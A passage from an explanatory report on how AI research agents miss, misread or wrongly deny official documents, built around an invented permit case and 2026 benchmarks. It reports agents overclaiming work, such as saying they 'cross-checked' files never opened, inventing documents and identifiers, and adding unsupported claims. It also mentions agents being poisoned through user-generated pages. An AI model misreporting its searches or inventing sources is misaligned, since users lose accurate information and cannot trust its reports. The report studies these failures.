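These questions were also easier to research than many regulatory ones, because each answer was on an ordinary web page, not behind a register's search form. The agents in *Deep Research Bench* could search and read pages but not click or type in them, so they could not have used such a form. *CIVI* and *Deep Research Bench* therefore don't show how often newer agents that can use search forms fail to get answers through them.

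An agent that can use the form still needs the right name, which in the Northfield case is Larkspur. In 2025, Bosse and colleagues observed that agents tended to build queries from the wording of the question and seldom considered which terms a document was likely to use. An agent with this habit would keep searching for "Northfield". Some agents also put long phrases in quotation marks, which returned no results, and one running on o3 repeatedly searched for an identifier it had made up for a nonexistent government document. The researchers did not count failures due to wrong names, and *CIVI* groups such failures with all the other reasons for not finding a page.

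### Searching for what the model already believes

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows that a model's own guesses can strongly influence its search. The study began with BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for obscure facts on the web. Some models could answer many of the questions without searching. With no tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts.

The researchers then traced where the key information in each search query had first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries started from an idea in the model's reasoning rather than something it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. If a model's reasoning suggests that Northfield had no permit, the model may search for "Northfield unpermitted turbines", which will bring up the mistaken news stories but not the permit.

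In another experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left the rest of the collection searchable. Without tools, six models had averaged 26.1%, with a question again counted as right if at least one of four attempts succeeded. When they searched the depleted collection, they averaged 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. Part of the drop might instead come from agents declining to answer from memory when they found no evidence, which is good behavior.

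The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depended on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both tests. A permit issued last month is this kind of fact, so a high score on an older search test is weak evidence that an agent would find it.

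### Rules that refer to other rules

Sometimes a search finds one primary document when the answer depends on several. For example, a statute may allow a cost "as prescribed by" a decree, which sets conditions, while an official notice sets the monetary limit. The notice may share few words with the user's question, so a search for similar text can return the statute and miss the notice. The agent then cites a real law but omits the limit needed to answer the question.

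*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces RegOps-Bench, a test built around this problem. Its 231 questions cover 12 Korean regulations, mostly about research funding, ranging from statutes to a practitioner's manual. A complete answer needs every article that governs the case, including exceptions and penalties. The paper calls this set of articles a "closure".

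Their own system starts with articles that resemble the question and then adds the articles in other documents that are linked to them by citation. It ranks all of these against three versions of the query: one with the user's exact words, one with only the general topic and conditions, and one that combines the two. An article's score depends on its best rank:

> score(*d*) = max over the three versions of 1 ÷ (*k* + rank of *d*)

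Here *d* is an article and *k* is a constant that reduces the difference between ranks. More common methods add the three values, which favours articles that rank moderately well for every version of the query. With *k* at 60, suppose a crucial exception ranks 1st for the general query but 100th for the other two, while a vaguely related article ranks 10th for all three. Adding the values gives the exception 0.029 and the other article 0.043. Taking only the highest value gives the exception 0.016 and the other article 0.014, so the exception ranks higher.

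Ju and Lee report substantial gains in finding and citing the right articles. They also tested existing systems on questions about American health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, and those systems already did about as well as the test could measure. This suggests that the links between rules cause much of the difficulty. But RegOps-Bench uses a fixed collection of 12 documents, while an agent on the open web must also discover that the notice exists and find the version in force.

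### When the agent sees the document but does not open it

Search engines often return more pages than an agent opens. *VisDocAgentBench* (2026), a test of finding visually rich documents, describes an agent whose last search ranked the target document 34th. The agent never examined it and left it out of the ten documents it submitted. Few people would have looked that far down the list either. But in a task that asked for the best figure available, Bosse and colleagues saw an agent running on o3 accept a poor-quality statistic when the second search result was a much better source.

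The agent in that case stopped as soon as it had something that looked like an answer. Bosse and colleagues found that agents often do this. Gemini 2.5 Pro came across a leaderboard and immediately reported its top score, which was wrong. On another task, o3 ran no searches, declared the data unavailable, and then guessed. They estimate that perhaps 5% to 10% of the best models' failures came from wrongly accepting something as the solution. They gave the agents only a few sentences of instructions, and note that more demanding ones might have produced more thorough work.

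An agent can also keep searching without making progress. In FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, Perplexity's agent ran essentially the same search six times on the question about excess deaths and never switched to the dataset that held the answer.

### When the agent cannot read what it opens

Many official sites use JavaScript to build the page in the browser, so a tool that downloads only the initial HTML may get an empty page. Other sites require a login or a CAPTCHA, or block automated visitors.

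In one FutureSearch example, agents had to find the original source of a claim that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. OpenAI's agent could not read the interactive map of cybersecurity jobs on the website CyberSeek, so it gave up and named the wrong source. Perplexity's agent persisted and traced the claim to job-postings data from a company called Lightcast.

In *RADAR*, World Bank researchers Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) looked for such barriers on government sites in 166 countries. They graded how well chatbots described public services and how well agents could reach the official page for obtaining a birth certificate. In every country, chatbots scored higher on describing services than agents scored, on average, on reaching the page. The average difference was 2.4 points out of 10, but the two scales measure different things, so the direction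 of the difference is more meaningful than its size.

Agents that read a page's code struggled with sites that rely heavily on JavaScript, while agents that worked from screenshots struggled with confusing layouts and broken buttons. Neither approach was better overall, with screenshots scoring higher in 82 countries, code in 83, and one tie. The agents had to reach a service rather than search a register, so the test shows that the barriers are widespread but not how often they hide a record. Jordan and colleagues also point out that users get no signal when a site blocks the agent. Someone who reads "no permit found" can't tell whether the agent searched the register or failed to reach it.

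In *AgentHeal* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues gave agents a link and then made the page unavailable. Average success fell from 89.4% when the page worked to 43.7% when it did not. The 43.7% reflects conduct as well as search skill, because an agent had to respect the site's access rules and respond correctly to what remained available. If an exact copy existed elsewhere, the agent had to use it. If only another version existed, the agent could use it but had to say so. If neither existed, the agent had to report the barrier and give no answer.

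Many agents accepted pages that had a similar title or topic but weren't the document they needed. An agent that couldn't access the state register might find the permit for a different Larkspur plant and report that permit's date. The citation would still lead to a real permit held by the right company.

Scanned documents cause a different problem, because a scan is a picture of a page and software must recognise the letters before the agent can search or quote them. Newer models can often read pictures directly, but only if the browsing tool passes the picture on. FutureSearch listed PDFs and images among the things OpenAI's agent read badly in February 2025, and Bosse and colleagues believed Claude's web search could not read PDFs at all at the time. Neither account separates scans from PDFs with ordinary text, so they are little help in estimating how often a blurred date would mislead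 an agent today.

Agents can avoid web pages by querying a database directly, but failures may then be harder to notice. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific databases that agents query through software, including the American and European registers of clinical trials. It confirmed 91 cases in which a request appeared to succeed but the result was incomplete or misleading. For instance, a database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might present them as the full set.

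Agents usually reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that the software might have cut results short. Singh and colleagues chose their test cases because the documentation contained signs of problems, so the 91 cases illustrate the danger but do not give a failure rate.

### When the agent reads the document but uses something else

*LiveBrowseComp* found that four models often ignored evidence they had retrieved in search experiments. The paper counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By that measure, the models used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the supporting documents they found. The true share may be higher, because a model could return to a document after more than three rounds, but the low figures are consistent with the case of the Good Food Institute report.

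Agents may lose track of what they have read. Bosse and colleagues counted the steps in which an agent would have done better by using information from earlier in its run, for example when it searched again for an article it had already found. This happened in 36% of GPT-4 Turbo's steps and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Of the three kinds of error they analysed, forgetting was the best predictor of a low score, but all three together explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

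Amendments make it harder to know which document to use. An agent that is asked about June but reads the April permit and misses a May amendment may copy every number correctly and still give outdated figures. *CIVI* doesn't test for this, because each of its answers comes from a single page. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of professional research tasks, reports that models tend to fail on judgements such as which version, scope or definition of the data applies, but it doesn't give a separate figure for versions.

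### Omission that looks like completeness

FutureSearch uses the phrase "misinformation by omission" for research that appears comprehensive but leaves out important material. Its main example is the table of Check Point's products, in which the agent listed 34 of 45 products. Of the table's 170 cells, 118 (69%) were correct. If each product had five cells, a complete table would have had 225, and the agent would have supplied only 52% of the correct information. A reader who checked the table line by line would still have found 69% of the cells correct.

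A reader can check the entries in a table by following their citations, but has no citation to follow for an entry that is missing. Suppose a user asks for all of Northfield's permits, and the agent lists four that the company holds in its own name. All four are genuine and accurately cited, but the list omits the permit for the turbines because it is in Larkspur's name.

Long lists are especially likely to have gaps. An agent with an independent 90% chance of finding each of 45 products would find all of them less than 1% of the time (0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.009). Often the agent doesn't know how many items there should be. Bosse and colleagues give the example of pathogens that have escaped from laboratories, for which nobody has a reliable total. Official registers may show how many entries match a search, and including that number in the report would let readers see whether anything was missing.

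*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) also found incomplete coverage in investment reports by four research agents from 2025. GPT-5 graded these reports and reports by professional analysts on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The agents scored between 2.00 and 2.09 for comprehensiveness, and the analysts scored 2.73. Overall, the agents scored between 2.02 and 2.31, and the analysts scored 2.84. In a trial, GPT-5 agreed with experts on 80% of comparisons between reports.

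Although the agents did worse than the analysts in some other respects, after six months share prices had moved in the direction of OpenAI's buy and sell recommendations 77% of the time, compared with 53% for the analysts' recommendations. The comprehensiveness score measures how thoroughly a report covers the expected topics, so it does not show whether an agent missed a particular company filing.

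### How far newer agents have improved

The early failures involved a product that OpenAI soon surpassed. In *Deep Research Bench*, ChatGPT running o3 with ordinary web search did better than any other commercial product, including OpenAI's deep research agent. Bosse and colleagues noticed that it tended to check its answers before finishing, which they thought might explain its success. They ran each product only once per task, but their judgement is somewhat credible because they had read many trajectories and had criticised OpenAI's earlier agent. FutureSearch mentioned the better result when it updated its article on the six failures in October 2025.

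Search also helps with official information. The models in *CIVI* scored 10 points higher on average with search than without it. Most models were less accurate on local questions than on federal ones, but GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate on the local questions. It searched for 93% of them and only 40% of the federal ones. A model can apparently close much of the gap if it detects where its own knowledge is limited and searches more often there.

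Giving an agent a register's own search tool removes one major obstacle. In 1,000 financial tasks, Chen and colleagues let models from 2026 search both the web and EDGAR, the US securities regulator's register of company filings. The models had to find the filings themselves.

| Model | Financial tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.9% |
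| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 19.4% |

These rates are low partly because the test is strict. The researchers had discarded the easier tasks, and an answer passed only if it got about a dozen items right and avoided several specified mistakes. An older model, Qwen3.5-27B, fully passed 6.7% of a smaller set of tasks but got 70.1% of the individual items right. After training on successful attempts at 400 other tasks, it passed 21.3% and got 85.3% of the items right. Its pass rate on a separate financial test also rose, from 29.6% to 51.9%, so training can teach at least some of this skill.

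Many of the failures happened after the agent had found the evidence. One task concerned SouthState, a bank whose allowance for bad loans had risen by 33%. Its total loans had grown by 39%, so the allowance had shrunk relative to the loans. All six models worked this out, but each then added a claim the filings did not support. Three attributed the change in the allowance to the bank's acquisitions. Unsupported claims appeared in 85.9% of failed answers, and errors about the scope or period of the data in 37.6%. Chen and colleagues do not say how many answers failed because the model never found the right filing.

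## Claiming that a document does not exist

An agent that misses the primary document can still accurately report that it found nothing, but it is wrong if it says the document does not exist. The residents who searched the state register for "Northfield" made this mistake.

People often treat three statements about a missing document as if they meant the same thing, but each needs different evidence.

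| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "I did not find a permit." | A record of where the agent searched, under which names and on what date |
| "The permit is not public." | Proof that the permit exists, and a sign that outsiders cannot read it, such as a notice from the agency that it is withholding the document |
| "No permit exists." | A search of every place that could hold the permit, under every name it could have, or a statement from each agency that could have issued one |

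Saying "the permit is not public" also implies that a permit exists. An agent that reaches a login page has established only that it can't get in. The permit may or may not be behind that page.

Denying that a document exists takes much more work than confirming it, because one genuine permit is enough to confirm that a permit exists, but any record the agent didn't see could disprove a denial. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026), a paper on using records to check whether someone met an obligation, similarly distinguishes a record missing from one set of search results from a record missing from everything available for inspection. It also distinguishes a record that is missing now from one that never arrived. A register that shows no permit today does not prove that there was none in May, because the agency might have since revoked a permit and removed it. To answer a question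 about 1 June, the agent would also need the register's history or evidence that the agency keeps old entries.

### The argument behind a denial

An agent that moves from a failed search to "Northfield had no permit" relies on an argument like this:

1. If an agency had issued a permit, there would be a record of it in some place that the agent could search.
2. The agent searched every such place.
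3. If the agent had come across the record, it would have recognised it.
4. The agent found no record.
5. Therefore, no agency issued a permit.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Anyone with the trajectory can check the fourth, and it is usually true.

The first premise is reasonable for air permits but not certain, since an agency may be slow to upload its files. Even a search of the whole register can't rule out a document that hasn't been uploaded. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a system that checks records of agents' actions and accepts that something is absent only after a negative result for every page. The paper adds that reading all the supplied text doesn't show that the text captured everything that happened.

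The third premise fails if the agent passes over "Larkspur Generation LLC" without knowing that Northfield owns it. Agents can also miss things in documents they have read completely. In one test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reviewed software files with four planted defects. It read all four affected files in full but reported only two of the defects.

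The second premise is the weakest because the permit could be in any of several registers, under any of several names. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a system for diagnosing search agents' failures, includes missing an official source in its first category of causes. But the agent needs this premise to reach its conclusion, so it may assume, without checking, that its search was complete.

The agent's report can then hide the gap from the reader. In another test of overclaiming, an agent had to check 240 files of mathematical proofs. It told the user that it had "cross-checked" them and reported none of the three planted defects, but it had never opened 219 of the files. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 told its user that it had read about 100 files in full and run only targeted text searches on the other 120 or so. This was roughly accurate and showed the user where a defect might remain. Neither task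 involved web research, but an agent that claims to have "reviewed the state's permit records" can mislead its reader in the same way.

Sometimes the agent's tools give it misleading information. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gives an example in which a tool searches a 1,261,167-character transcript for a word but stops after the first 1,000,000 characters, missing the last 21%. In one version of the tool's message, the agent reads that the tool searched the full text and that it may report the word as absent from the transcript. A clearer version includes the limit and an instruction not to report the word as absent. An agent that received the first message could reason correctly and still report that a word was absent when it was in the transcript.

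### How much a failed search proves

A failed search is still evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how strong it is. Let *p* be the probability that the permit exists, as judged before the search. Let *r* be the search's recall, which is the probability that it finds a permit that does exist. After a search that finds nothing,

> P(permit exists) = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

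Suppose that most companies with turbines like Northfield's have permits, so *p* is 0.8, and that the search finds an existing permit 70% of the time. There are two ways for it to find nothing. Either the permit exists and the search misses it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or there is no permit, which has a probability of 0.2. Together these make 0.44, so the probability that the permit exists is

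> 0.24 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 55%

The permit is still more likely to exist than not, so an agent that answered "no" in every case like this one would be wrong more often than right. If recall were 90%, the probability that the permit exists would be about 29%. At 99%, it would be 0.008 ÷ 0.208, or about 4%, and "no" would be a fairly safe answer.

The calculation assumes that the search never produces a false match, such as another company's permit that the agent mistakes for Northfield's. It also assumes that 0.8 is a sensible starting probability. If the permit had been only 50% likely to exist before the search, the search with 70% recall would leave a probability of 23%. The calculation also ignores everything else the agent might know, including the news stories.

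The most doubtful assumption is that the average recall applies to this permit. Suppose the search finds every permit filed under a company's familiar name and none filed under a subsidiary's. If 70% of permits are under the familiar name, the average recall is 70%, but the search cannot find Larkspur's permit. If an agent already suspected that the permit was in a subsidiary's name, searching for "Northfield" should not change its estimate of 80%.

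For the same reason, more searches don't always provide more evidence. If three searches each have a 70% chance of finding the permit if it exists, and their failures are independent, three misses lower the probability that it exists to about 10%. But if all three look for "Northfield" in the same index, the second and third will fail whenever the first does, so the probability stays at the 55% it reached after the first. A single search under "Larkspur" would provide more evidence than ten more under "Northfield".

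### When a missing entry justifies a "no"

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a missing entry justifies a negative answer. Its benchmark, CROWN-QA, gives a model evidence and a question about something the evidence does not mention. The model must choose between "Certified-Negative", which means the evidence justifies a "no", and "Unknown".

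The right choice depends on two scopes. *S*(*q*) is everything the question *q* asks about, and *S*(*E*) is everything the evidence *E* claims to cover. A "no" is justified only if

> *E* covers *S*(*E*) completely, and *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*)

The symbol ⊆ means that the first scope lies entirely inside the second. If either condition fails, the right answer is "Unknown".

In the Northfield case, *S*(*q*) includes every air permit that covered the turbines before 1 June, whoever held it. A page of web results fails the first condition because it shows only part of what exists. A full list of the permits in Northfield's own name meets the first condition but fails the second, because the question also covers permits held by subsidiaries. A full list of the air permits that all the responsible agencies had issued for the site by 1 June would meet both.

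In terms of Bayes' rule, a search that meets both conditions has a recall of 100%, so if it finds nothing, the probability that the permit exists is zero. Few real searches are that good, so the two conditions are best seen as the standard for an unqualified "no".

A model can make two errors. *Over-closure* means answering "no" when the evidence leaves the question open. *Under-closure* means answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies a "no". An agent that had the full list of permits for the site, saw that none covered the turbines and still reported that it couldn't tell would be guilty of under-closure. Min and colleagues measure each error as a share of the cases in which it was possible:

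> over-closure rate = P(model answers "no", given that the right answer is "unknown")
>
> under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown", given that the right answer is "no")

Both rates are necessary because a model could get a perfect score on one by always giving the same answer. A model that never answered "no" would have an over-closure rate of 0% but an under-closure rate of 100%.

CROWN-Synth, one of CROWN-QA's two datasets, contains 5,000 invented examples in 2,500 pairs, on subjects such as student records, grant rules and lists of conditions that make a drug unsafe. The examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how the evidence is described. In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence is three titles that don't match. In the first version, the titles come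 from the conference's "master index", so the answer is "no". In the second, they come from its "highlights digest", so the answer is "unknown". The second version's evidence is incomplete like this in half of the pairs. In the rest, it is complete but covers too narrow a scope, such as only one of the conference's tracks.

CROWN-Real has 1,599 examples in 533 sets of three, based on lists of research papers and American drug labels. In one set, the question is whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees either the full section, one subsection or a summary of highlights. None of them contains the phrase, but only the full section justifies answering "no".

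### How often models deny too much

Min and colleagues tested three small models with seven prompts each. The simplest prompt asked for a classification without explaining the rule. Others stated the rule, asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to choose "unknown" when unsure, or asked it to review its first answer. The last two prompts in the table made the model describe the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before judging. The table shows the error rates on CROWN-Synth, in per cent.

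| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: over-closure | Qwen3.5-9B: under-closure | Claude Haiku 4.5: over-closure | Claude Haiku 4.5: under-closure | Gemma-4-12B: over-closure | Gemma-4-12B: under-closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2 | 21.6 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 24.8 | 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 13.0 | 30.6 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 31.0 | 6.8 |
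| Rule and review | 8.8 | 42.3 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| Scopes | 20.4 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 55.6 | 1.9 |
| Scopes and reasoning | 24.6 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 6.6 | 40.3 | 1.6 |

Without the rule, every model was more prone to over-closure than to under-closure. Training that discourages abstention could contribute, but the experiment did not test causes. Stating the rule helped all three models, but no prompt solved the problem. Even with the prompt that made it most accurate overall, each model wrongly answered "no" to between 12% and 25% of the questions that the evidence left open.

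Some prompts mostly replaced one error with the other. Asking Qwen to review its first answer reduced over-closure from 26.9% to 8.8% but raised under-closure from 13.2% to 42.3%. The same instruction increased Gemma's over-closure. Telling agents to "double-check before saying no" could therefore make one too reluctant to conclude that a document doesn't exist and another more likely to conclude this wrongly.

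The models over-closed more often when the evidence was incomplete than when it was complete but too narrow in scope. Without the rule, over-closure was 59% on incomplete evidence and 16% on narrow evidence for Qwen, 68% and 14% for Haiku, and 98% and 54% for Gemma. This is a problem for research agents because web search results are nearly always incomplete.

The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that the evidence was incomplete. With a prompt that included the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, they correctly answered "no" for 92% to 99% of sources such as a "master index", but "unknown" for only 7% to 22% of sources such as a "highlights digest". When the text stated whether the list was complete, the models got both halves of at least 95% of pairs right with the same prompt. They could apply the rule but often didn't recognise an incomplete source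 from its name.

Results from the prompts that asked for the two scopes point to the same weakness. When a model using the simpler of these prompts got the wrong answer, Min and colleagues looked for the first mistake in its response. That mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered (45% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model).

A reader could dispute some of the labels. A "master index" might omit a late paper, and a "briefing summary" of a very short list could include everything on it. The right answers came from the rules that generated the examples, not from human judges. But the models made similar errors with real lists of papers. The next table shows how often the models answered correctly when they had the rule and reasoned step by step.

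| Evidence shown | Right answer | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All titles from both collections in the question | No | 88.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All titles from one of the collections | Unknown | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Some titles from both collections | Unknown | 66.5% | 27.8% | 3.4% |

The models did much better with drug label highlights, which carry a warning that they do not include all the information needed to use the drug. With the same prompt, the models correctly answered "unknown" for 85% to 100% of these. The warning alone was not enough for every model: Haiku answered only 19% correctly when the prompt didn't state the rule.

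CROWN-QA tests reasoning about text that the researchers supplied, so the models did not have to search for anything, and the right answer was never "yes". The models were also far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a current research agent would wrongly deny that a permit exists. But a research agent's task is harder in one respect, because the agent has to work out from its own trajectory which registers, names and dates it has covered, whereas CROWN-QA describes the source of its evidence in a sentence.

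### Testing whether an agent looked first

In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) tested an agent that had to do its own searching. The program of the same name compares the agent's recorded searches with the evidence it needed to check. Flynt ran it on 60 days of records from an invented company, which contained 22,530 events across nine systems, including chat, email and support tickets.

In one part of the test, "Silence", the agent must say whether something happened, such as whether anyone wrote a report after a customer's complaint. The correct answer is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others. For each question, GroundEval has a list of the places the agent must search. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the trajectory for 70%, because an agent can guess "no" and be right.

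Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 39 of these questions. With search, the model answered 14 correctly, a score of 0.359 out of 1, and scored 0.421 for its trajectories. When it had no access to the records and had to guess, it answered 19 correctly, a score of 0.487. The difference of five questions is too small to show that searching made the answers worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

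In one case, an agent had to determine whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on 2 March 2026 in Confluence, a document-sharing program. The page existed, but the agent never opened it. It answered that Jamie had created no such page and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant one, citing a meeting and a different page as evidence. The answer scored 0, and partial credit for the steps the agent took brought the combined score to 0.191.

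Flynt then gave two other models the question and the agent's answer to grade. Kimi-K2.6 gave the answer 0.9 and credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date", while ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Neither model had the right answer or the record of the agent's searches, which readers of research reports often lack too, so both could judge only whether the explanation was plausible.

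A test of one model on an invented company can't establish Flynt's claim that this kind of failure is "common rather than exceptional". GroundEval also requires a person to approve the list of places to search. For Northfield, that list would include the state, local and federal registers, searched under the names of Northfield and each of its subsidiaries. An agent on the open web would have to draw up the list itself. If it left out the subsidiaries, it could search every place on its list and still reach the wrong answer.

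### Denied documents and invented ones

There are few documented cases of a research agent denying that a real regulatory filing exists. The closest match in the studies covered here is Flynt's Confluence page, which belonged to a fictional company. FutureSearch's researchers saw an agent running on o3 declare some data unavailable without searching for it, but the claim was not about an official filing.

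The lack of published cases is weak evidence about how often agents wrongly claim that a document does not exist. When an agent reports that a permit does not exist, the reader has no citation to check, so a mistake may go unnoticed. People who do notice it may not publish the case.

The opposite error, describing a document that does not exist, has a clearer example. In July 2025, Axios asked ChatGPT for background on the confidential filing that the investment company Wealthfront had made to go public. ChatGPT described an investor deck (a slide presentation for potential investors), including financial figures, the banks involved and the length of the document. As far as Axios could tell, ChatGPT had invented the whole deck.

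When a filing is confidential, an agent should distinguish between whether a document exists, whether it is public and whether the agent has found it. In Wealthfront's case, ChatGPT supplied the contents of a document it had not seen. It could have said that Wealthfront had filed, that the filing was not public and that it had found no investor deck. It would also have been wrong to say that no filing existed because none was available to read, but an agent that has learned only to avoid that mistake might still describe documents it has not seen.

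### Rules for reporting a failed search

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that agents working inside companies should distinguish a search that worked and found nothing from a search that failed. Song gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has no spare capacity because the database did not respond. Under the proposed rule, the system labels each piece of required evidence as found, an empty match, a failed lookup or out of date. Unless the evidence was found, the agent must say what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or refer the decision to a person.

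In Song's scheme, a search that finds no match can justify a "no" only if someone has already established that the source covers the whole question. Song recommends that developers examine the records themselves to learn which places and periods they cover, how often they change and how they represent missing values. For a permit register, a developer might check whether it includes subsidiaries and how long new permits take to appear.

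If the register's search page fails to load, the search has zero recall, so by Bayes' rule the probability that Northfield's permit exists stays at 80%. An agent that treats the error as an empty list of results lowers its estimate without any evidence.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives another rule for Sauron, its system for checking the work of other agents. Sauron must never claim an absence that is broader than its search. If it has checked every recorded action, it can conclude that an agent never used a certain tool. If a search for a phrase finds nothing, or Sauron sees only part of a file, it can't conclude anything about the material it hasn't examined. Sauron's searches return at most 20 matches by default, so the rule also guards against errors caused by that limit.

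The two rules together determine what an agent could write about Northfield after different searches.

| What happened | What the agent can report |
|---|---|
| The state register returned no entries for "Northfield" | "The state register has no entry under 'Northfield'. I did not search under the names of its subsidiaries." |
| The register's search page did not load | "I could not search the state register, so I don't know whether there was a permit." |
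| The agent read a full copy of the register from March | "The register listed no permit for the turbines in March. I could not check later entries." |
| The agent read full lists of the site's air permits, up to 1 June, from every agency that could have issued one | "No agency had issued an air permit for the turbines before 1 June." |

Neither paper tests how much its rule improves an agent's answers. Song's examples are constructed, and Song says they are not controlled experiments. Sanayei and colleagues report that Sauron detected 97% of the faults they planted in records of agents' work and raised false alarms on 2% of clean records, but they did not measure how much the rule about absence contributed.

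An agent could also follow both rules by refusing to answer anything. Song therefore counts an "avoidable abstention" as a separate error and sets a limit on how often it may happen. An abstention is avoidable if the agent had the evidence and the authority to answer. For example, if the agent has read the permit issued to Larkspur and the filing that names Larkspur as Northfield's subsidiary, "I could not confirm whether there was a permit" is also a wrong answer.

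## Social media, summaries and repeated claims as evidence

An agent that never opens Northfield's permit can still read residents' posts and two news stories reporting that the company had no permit. Its answer then depends on how much weight it gives each page and whether it notices that the news stories repeat the posts.

### Authority depends on the question

A source has authority on a question if the people behind it were in a position to know the answer, so the same page can be excellent evidence on one question and poor evidence on another.

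| Source | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's post | What the resident claimed, saw or heard | Which permits the agency has issued |
| A news story | What the people it quotes said | The contents of a permit the reporter never read |
| Northfield's website | What the company tells the public | Whether the company obeyed its permit |
| The permit | What the agency allowed, to whom and from when | Whether the turbines stayed within the limits |

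How official a page looks doesn't always show how good its evidence is. User-generated content, meaning material that the public posts on sites such as Reddit, forums and social networks, can be good evidence of what the poster saw. Someone who lives beside the plant can testify that the turbines were running on Tuesday night, and may be the only person who can. But the same resident knows about the permit only from searching the register, which anyone can do.

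Language models can respond to apparent authority without checking it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source for a claim changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing in the text confirmed the attribution.

### Why ten copies are one piece of evidence

An echo is a page that repeats a claim found on other pages and adds no independent evidence. Bayes' rule shows why echoes shouldn't make anyone more confident. Suppose again that there is an 80% chance that Northfield had a permit, so the odds that it had none are 1 to 4. Suppose also that someone who looks into the matter is three times as likely to report "no permit" when there is none as when there is one. After *n* people have investigated independently and all reported "no permit",

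> odds of no permit = ¼ × 3ⁿ

One report raises the probability to about 43% (odds of 0.75). Ten independent reports raise it above 99.99%. But if one person investigates and nine others copy the result, the probability stays at about 43%, because the nine would have copied the claim whether or not it was true.

Sources can also make the same mistake without copying each other, as residents would if each searched the register only for "Northfield". A reporter who phones the agency before repeating the claim does add evidence, so an agent has to find out what each writer based the claim on, and the page may not include that.

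*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models heavily discount exact repeats. Paraphrases seem harder for them to spot. Yang, Zeng and Li, whose own experiments appear below, cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which research agents treated reworded copies of one false claim as independent support.

Using several agents doesn't remove the problem if they all read the same pages. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared a feed of evidence. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% whether the group took a majority vote or a judge reviewed the reports, even though the judge could see the original material. The paper warns that the common source becomes harder to recognise as agents summarise reports and pass them on. It suggests that each summary record which evidence supports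 a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

### How often agents use user-generated content

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) counted how often agents retrieved and cited pages from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. They put 176 questions to three openly available agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and to versions of OpenAI's and Google's research agents. For the two commercial agents, they could see which pages the reports cited but not which pages were retrieved.

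| Agent | User-generated share of retrieved pages | Citations in all reports | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 1,945 | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 4,956 | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 428 | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Unknown | 5,157 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI deep research | Unknown | 748 | 0.4% |

STORM and Co-STORM cited user-generated pages about as often as they retrieved them, so they don't seem to have filtered these pages out when writing. Of the two commercial agents, Google's cited 623 user-generated pages and OpenAI's cited three. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether OpenAI's agent retrieved fewer such pages, rejected more of them, or used them without citing them.

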